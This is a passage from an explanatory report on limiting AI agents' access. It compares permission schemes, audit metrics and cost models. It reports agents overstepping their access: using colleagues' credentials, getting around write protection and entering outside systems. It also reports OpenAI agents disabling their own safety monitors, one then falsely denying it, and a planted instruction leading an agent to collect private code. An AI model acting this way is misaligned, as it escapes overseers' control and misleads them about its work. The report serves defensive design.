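All of these models are older than the current leading ones. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three more recent models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, on a related question. They took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one as the user, steering toward a situation that might lead the agent to overreach. With three situations and three models, this made 900 tests.

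On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most overeager, the models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven sessions in ten scored 1. But overreach varied widely by situation. The models used a colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 percent of sessions, while the rate for the most common kind of overreach reached 94 percent. In another situation, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be write-protected. When a written project rule forbade getting around the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did.

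These results suggest that newer models still differ in how they treat a written limit, so a company that changes its model should repeat its own tests. The results don't show how the three models would score on ToolPrivBench, where every tool is permitted.

### Persistence or gaming

An agent that uses excess access may only be trying hard to finish its task, or it may be gaming its limits by using the access for its own purposes or hiding what it has done. The benchmark results mostly look like persistence. Errors increased the two Qwen models' use of powerful tools, and advice to retry reduced it. FORTIS also identifies convenience as a cause, since models chose broad tools most often when those tools were easier to use. In both benchmarks, the extra access gave agents only an easier way to do what the user wanted.

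Companies' accounts of real incidents largely agree. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a limit, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused access to it for a time. In one minor case, the model started a session with more access than the job required, an example of over-privileged selection outside a benchmark.

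Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic found that the models acted recklessly and tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the exercise. In a simulation of the most serious incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the model originally involved.

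The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October, two OpenAI agents weakened the software that monitored them during internal coding jobs. One, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat application, turned off security alerts. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade oversight. The false denial is hard to explain by zeal alone, although an agent can also misreport its work by mistake.

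*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, sensibly scores overreach and deception separately. It lists 25 incidents with elements of both, including five in which the agent's steps could have fooled a user even on closer review. So persistence explains much, but not all, of what agents do with excess access.

A deployer can limit access without first settling whether an agent is persistent or deceptive. Labels and instructions work only if the agent takes them into account, which a persistent agent sometimes does and a deceptive one may only appear to do. If the software enforces the access grant, neither kind of agent can use a tool outside it.

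### Labels for choosing, enforcement for limits

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of a company's tasks run into errors like those in ToolPrivBench, and that its agent behaves like Qwen3.5-397B. The agent would use a powerful tool in about 386 tasks with no guidance, 365 with labels, and 197 with labels and the instruction. If the grant left out the powerful tools, the agent would use them in none. Some tasks might then wait for a person, but a second attempt would have completed every task in the benchmark.

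Training a model to prefer weaker tools reduces over-privileged choices but does not eliminate them. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its rate of such choices fell from 64.9 to 27.0 percent. Ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, was not an effective substitute. It lowered one model's rate from 68.8 to 62.5 percent and raised another's from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

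The software around a model can affect how often an agent exceeds its scope more than the choice of model does. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several coding products, and the share of runs with out-of-scope actions varied from 1.1 to 27.7 percent. In OpenHands, which pauses to ask before continuing, the share was 0.2 to 4.5 percent for every model they tested. The products differ in other ways too, so the pauses may not fully explain the low rates.

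A company can also give agents less reason to use stronger tools. If temporary errors prompt the switch, the software can retry a failed call a few times before reporting the error to the agent. It should do this only when retrying is safe, since a payment that seems to have failed may have gone through.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes a way to combine visible labels with outside enforcement. An agent starts with little access and can borrow more for a limited time, within a maximum set by its owner. The agent sees what each extra permission costs, while separate software issues the permissions, keeps the budget and takes access back when the time runs out. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A multiplier then raises the cost as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

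multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the combination already held).

The main example of a forbidden combination is access to untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. An agent with one of the three pays 1.5 times the basic cost for extra access, and an agent with two pays three times the basic cost. The software does not grant the third at any price. An agent can't give back one of the three to make room for another, because what it has read may still be in its conversation. In the invented office, an agent that had read a personnel file and an email from a stranger could not then get a tool for sending mail outside the company, even if it had returned its HR access.

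The paper presents a design but no test results. An agent that ignores the prices will spend its budget quickly and then have to wait or ask its owner for more.

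## Comparing schemes on one example and auditing the result

Levels, compartments and task grants fail in different ways, and applying all three to one task makes the differences easy to count. Suppose a manager in the invented office asks an agent to prepare her for a client meeting. The agent needs ten of the office's 1,000 documents: eight Public or Internal ones and two Restricted client files. All figures about this office are illustrative.

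### One task under three schemes

With levels alone, the agent needs a Restricted grant to read the two client files, and that grant gives it access to the whole store. If the scheme also has compartments, the agent can instead hold (Restricted, {Clients}), which covers the 800 Public and Internal documents and the 50 client files. A task grant gives access only to the ten documents it lists.

| Scheme | Documents opened | Restricted documents opened | Restricted documents the task didn't need | Tasks interrupted |
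|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 1,000 | 200 | 198 | 0% |
| Levels and compartments | 850 | 50 | 48 | 0% |
| Task grant | 10 | 2 | 0 | 40% |

The interruptions happen because a person, or more likely a model, has to write the list before the agent starts. If each of the ten needed documents has an independent 5 percent chance of being left out, the list is complete with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of tasks, the agent has to stop and ask. The zeros in the last column depend on the manager choosing the right level and compartment.

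Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured a similar tradeoff with permissions instead of documents. The test used 600 written tasks from a made-up company with six departments. Each task came with the smallest set of permissions it needed from a list of 15, which included reading a database and emailing outsiders. Exposure was scored by counting riskier permissions more heavily. A fixed ceiling for each department removed 27.9 percent of the exposure created by giving every agent all 15 permissions. Adding a small language model that predicted each task's permissions from its description raised the reduction to 84.4 percent.

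Some of that gain came from removing permissions that tasks needed, because the measure counts every removal as an improvement. On 100 test tasks, the model withheld at least one needed permission in 21 percent and granted at least one unneeded permission in 23 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, working from six examples, withheld a needed permission in 11 percent of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42 percent. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that such a model should be used to block real work only if fewer than 10 percent of tasks lost a needed permission and precision was at least 0.90. Neither model met that standard at any setting.

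For a task that needs ten documents, a 21 percent interruption rate would mean that the model omits about 2 percent of the needed documents. But Noyan's tasks used a short list of permissions, and a model choosing among 1,000 documents might do worse. In an earlier dataset by Noyan, a model that labelled the permissions for 60 tasks had a wrongful denial rate of 4.4 percent after human review. The assumed 5 percent is therefore plausible, though no one has measured the rate on a document store.

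### Wrong labels and staff time

Now suppose staff have mislabeled 4 percent of the Restricted documents, eight in all, as Internal with no compartment. Under both label-based schemes, every agent cleared for Internal can open them, including agents that only answer questions about travel policy. Under levels and compartments, the agent preparing for the client meeting gains access to about six sensitive HR, Legal and Finance files; the other two are client files, which it could open anyway. If staff had got only the level wrong and kept the compartment, a file marked (Internal, {HR}) would still be closed to any agent outside HR.

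A task grant gives access to these eight documents only if the list includes them. The labels can still mislead whoever checks the list, since a salary file marked Internal looks harmless.

A fuller comparison has to include people's time. Suppose the office runs 1,000 tasks like this one each year. Giving the documents levels takes ten hours a year, and assigning compartments and keeping their member lists takes another 20. A model writes the task grants, but a person spends six minutes dealing with each document it leaves out, which adds up to 50 hours a year. An exposure is one Restricted document open to an agent during a task that doesn't need it. Levels alone produce 198,000 exposures a year, levels with compartments produce 48,000, and task grants produce none.

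If the company would spend x minutes of staff time to prevent 1,000 exposures, the yearly costs in hours are:

levels: 10 + 198x/60

levels and compartments: 30 + 48x/60

task grants: 50

Levels alone cost least when x is below 8, compartments when it is between 8 and 25, and task grants when it is above 25. The next table starts with x = 15 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Levels | Levels and compartments | Task grants | Cheapest |
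|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 42 | 50 | Compartments |
| x is 5 | 27 | 34 | 50 | Levels |
| x is 60 | 208 | 78 | 50 | Task grants |
| Grants miss 2% of needed documents | 60 | 42 | 20 | Task grants |
| Grants miss 10% | 60 | 42 | 100 | Compartments |
| The two Restricted files are in different compartments | 60 | 55 | 50 | Task grants |
| Only 100 tasks a year | 15 | 31 | 5 | Task grants |

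The miss rate makes a large difference, and a company can measure its own within a few weeks by counting the requests that people had to approve. x is a guess, but it only has to be accurate enough to place the company below 8, between 8 and 25, or above 25. With 100 tasks a year, labelling 1,000 documents isn't worth the trouble unless staff need the labels for something else.

These totals leave out the eight mislabelled documents. If the office also ran 6,000 tasks a year with Internal grants, those documents would add 48,000 exposures, as many as remain in all the client work under the Clients compartment. Moving the client work to task grants wouldn't prevent these exposures, because the other agents would still have their Internal grants, so somebody has to find and relabel the documents.

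### What to measure

Wei and Xiong propose six metrics for agents' access. One of them compares C, the set of things a grant allows, with E, the smallest set that an adequate plan would need:

over-grant index = |C \ E| / |C ∪ E|.

The index divides what the grant allows beyond the need by everything either granted or needed. For the documents in the client task, it is 0.990 with levels alone and 0.988 with compartments, although the compartments block access to 150 Restricted documents. A list that omits a needed document but grants nothing unneeded scores 0, the same as a perfect list. An audit should therefore count the unneeded documents, separate the harmful ones from the rest, and record refusals.

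Another of their metrics, the share of a grant that the agent uses, has a different fault, because an agent that needlessly opened all 850 documents would score 100 percent. Wei and Xiong also measure how long an agent can keep acting after someone revokes its grant, and how often a retry repeats an action, such as paying an invoice twice. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the six metrics at scale.

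Zhou and Zhang point out that a normal, successful run may never touch the excess access. They would test agents in controlled environments where permissions change and services fail partway through a task, and measure unused permissions, plans that the software wrongly rejects, and how often it interrupts the user. This suits testing before deployment. In daily use, a company can keep these seven measures:

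| Measure | What to count | Suggests the scheme is too coarse | Suggests the scheme is too fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-access | Items a grant opened that a reviewer of the finished task finds it didn't need | Many harmful items per task | Almost none, while refusals are common |
| Needed access refused | Share of tasks in which the software refused something the task needed | Almost none, while over-access is large | Refusals regularly delay ordinary work |
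| Prompts per task | Prompts people saw, divided by completed tasks | None, even before serious actions | Several for routine work |
| Share of prompts approved | Approvals divided by prompts | People refuse because one request covers too much | People approve nearly everything, and the requests were harmless |
| Label errors | Mistakes in a random sample that someone relabels from scratch | Few mistakes, but items with the same label need different rules | Careful labellers often disagree |
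| Age of labels | Time since somebody last confirmed each label | One label covers items that should expire at different times | Overdue reviews pile up |
| Unused permissions | Share of granted permissions that nobody used in a year | A large share | Almost none, and unusual tasks fail |

A high approval rate can mean that the prompts are unnecessary or that people have stopped reading them, as many seem to have done with coding agents. A company can find out which is true by planting a few requests that anyone paying attention would refuse. An old label may still be correct. A personnel file, for example, may need the same one for decades, so the company should check old labels for errors as well as measuring their age.

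An audit has to sample documents marked Internal, because all eight dangerous mistakes are among them. An auditor who checks only documents marked Restricted will find needless restrictions but none of those mistakes. In the invented office, a random sample of 50 of the 408 Internal documents would miss all eight mistakes about 35 percent of the time, and a sample of 150 would do so about 2 percent of the time.

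### How much access goes unused

Unused permissions are the one measure with published figures from very large systems. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* covers more than 500 assessments of companies' cloud accounts and finds that people and programs used 1 percent of the permissions they held. The next edition, the *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*, covers 209 million accounts, puts the figure at 2 percent, and classifies half of all permissions as high-risk. The two editions cover different sets of customers, so the increase doesn't show that anyone tightened access.

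Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, and reports that workers used 4 percent of those permissions over 90 days. Oso sells authorization software and did the research with Cyera, a data security company. The 4 percent figure combines two problems, idle accounts and active workers who hold more permissions than they use. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), only four in 100 workers did anything in most applications, and those who did used 17 percent of their permissions. (Multiplying the two gives about 0.7 percent rather than 4, so active workers must have held far more permissions than idle ones, or the figures count different things.) Microsoft's 2023 report also found more than 60 percent of accounts inactive for 90 days. A company can close an idle account without redesigning anything,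 but an active worker with five times the permissions she uses may have a role that is too coarse.

Oso also distinguishes between using a permission and using the data it gives access to. Someone who is allowed to read documents and reads one has fully used that permission. The agent preparing for the client meeting would therefore have no unused reading permission, even though it opened only ten of 850 documents. Oso found that workers touched 9 percent of the sensitive records they could reach. A company that counts only unused permissions will miss most of the excess access within a compartment.

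These figures are for people and ordinary programs, but a Cloud Security Alliance survey report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), found that agents often borrow a person's account or a shared one, along with its permissions. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that in 18 percent of organizations, Amazon's AI services could take on roles with seriously excessive permissions. Microsoft, Oso, Cyera and Tenable all sell security products, so they have an interest in reporting large numbers.

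In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 applications made of small programs that run on Amazon's cloud when something triggers them, and worked out from the source code which permissions each application needed. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions, but the code needed only 1,896. By the study's averages, about 98 percent of the granted permissions belonged to 184 applications whose developers had used wildcards, which grant every operation matching a pattern. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

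Activity logs show what a program used recently, so they can miss needs that reading its code would reveal. Amazon's Access Analyzer generates a narrower policy from recent activity, and *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that the result may be too strict. If an agent prepares one audit file a year, a 90-day log has about a one-in-four chance of including that work. An administrator who removed every permission unused in those 90 days would probably prevent the agent from preparing the next year's file.

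Code is less helpful with an agent, but a company can remove permissions one at a time, as *Aletheia* does in testing, and watch for refusals in daily work. It can start with the permissions that could do the most damage. When Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested their reduced permissions on five applications, they traced only one real failure to the reductions.

### A mixed design

The three schemes can be combined to use the strengths of each. In the invented office, every agent could start with read access to Public and Internal documents. To access Restricted documents, an agent would need a task grant that names them and expires. The company could keep compartments only for HR and Clients, where a leak would do the most harm, and use them to limit what a task grant may include.

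For the client meeting, the agent would have the 800 ordinary documents and a grant for two client files. Only those two could be missing from the list, so at the same 5 percent miss rate, the agent would have to stop in about 10 percent of tasks instead of 40 percent. It would have no Restricted documents it didn't need. With half the compartments to maintain, the yearly total in the earlier model would be about 30 hours, compared with 42 for levels and compartments. But the total would be lower with levels alone if exposure mattered little, or with task grants alone if they missed only 2 percent of documents or the office ran only 100 tasks a year.

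This total doesn't include the added exposure from dropping the Legal and Finance compartments. If an attacker or a mistake led the model to put too much in the task grant, an agent limited to (Restricted, {Clients}) could reach 150 Restricted documents, instead of 50 with all four compartments, because the 100 Legal and Finance files would no longer have compartments.

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends a similar arrangement, with a minimal role and extra access that ends when the work does. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives more detail on the timing. In its example, read access lasts up to 60 minutes and write access up to 20, and the agent can give up either early. In a simulated bug fix, the agent reads first and requests write access only after finding the problem, so it has write access for six minutes instead of 20. The simulation illustrates the design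 but doesn't show that real agents would behave this way.

The starting access also has to change as the work does. The paper proposes software that would look for permissions an agent borrows in task after task and suggest that the owner make them permanent. It would also suggest removing starting permissions the agent never uses. The owner decides in both cases, since frequent use shows that a permission is useful but not that it is safe to leave open all the time.

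### Objections to the mixed design

A broad policy can cancel the benefit of narrower ones used alongside it. In the study of cloud applications, about 74 percent of permissions were unnecessary when one policy covered all of an application's functions, compared with 41 percent when each function had its own policy and 88 percent when an application had both kinds. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe the last figure as falling between the other two, but it is higher than either. Only 19 applications had both kinds, and the figure may be higher because those applications were more complicated. Still, every function can use any permission in a shared policy, however narrow its own policy is, and the same is true of an agent's starting access.

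In the office, that starting access lets every agent open the eight sensitive documents marked Internal, along with hundreds of individually harmless documents that may reveal something in combination. These are good reasons to keep the starting access smaller than "everything Internal" where the work allows, and to spend most of the labelling audit on documents every agent can read.

Task grants may also be too inaccurate to rely on. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that leading models withhold access a task needs and grant access it doesn't, and Noyan found the same two errors in tests. The mixed design limits the damage from both, because a missing grant can affect only the few Restricted documents and a mistaken grant can't give access beyond the compartments. But it can't make the grants accurate, and if people answer each prompt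 by approving whatever the agent asks for, the grants will gradually come to match the agent's requests. Standing rules would reduce the number of prompts, but in Yan's experiment they blocked less overreach than asking every time.

Expiry gives limited protection because taking a permission back doesn't remove what the agent has already read, and an agent can send a secret out in seconds. In the elastic design's simulated attack, a planted instruction tells an agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. A fixed rule stops the publication, but the agent gets access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out and it loses access to all of them. Actions that nobody can undo therefore need a ban or a separate approval, however short the grant is. Microsoft also warns that temporary access becomes permanent unless it ends automatically.

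Fixed bans also stop legitimate work. Noyan tested rules that ban dangerous combinations of permissions. When nothing else narrowed the agent's access to fit the task, the rules reduced exposure in three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent but blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. With the task model in place, they added no measurable benefit. In the elastic design, an agent that has read both private code and text from strangers can't write to a public repository, even when its user wants to publish that code. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent has to read the same material again. Somebody must then approve an exception or prepare a clean copy for a separate session.

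A mixed design is also harder to understand. When the software refuses access to a file, the cause may be the file's level, its compartment or a grant that has just expired, and a different person may be responsible for each. Under the elastic design, the software would give the agent the reason for the refusal and suggest a less demanding alternative where there is one. But an agent under an attacker's influence could use the same messages to find out which files are sensitive. Vaguer messages would reveal less, but staff would have to work out the cause of more refusals themselves.
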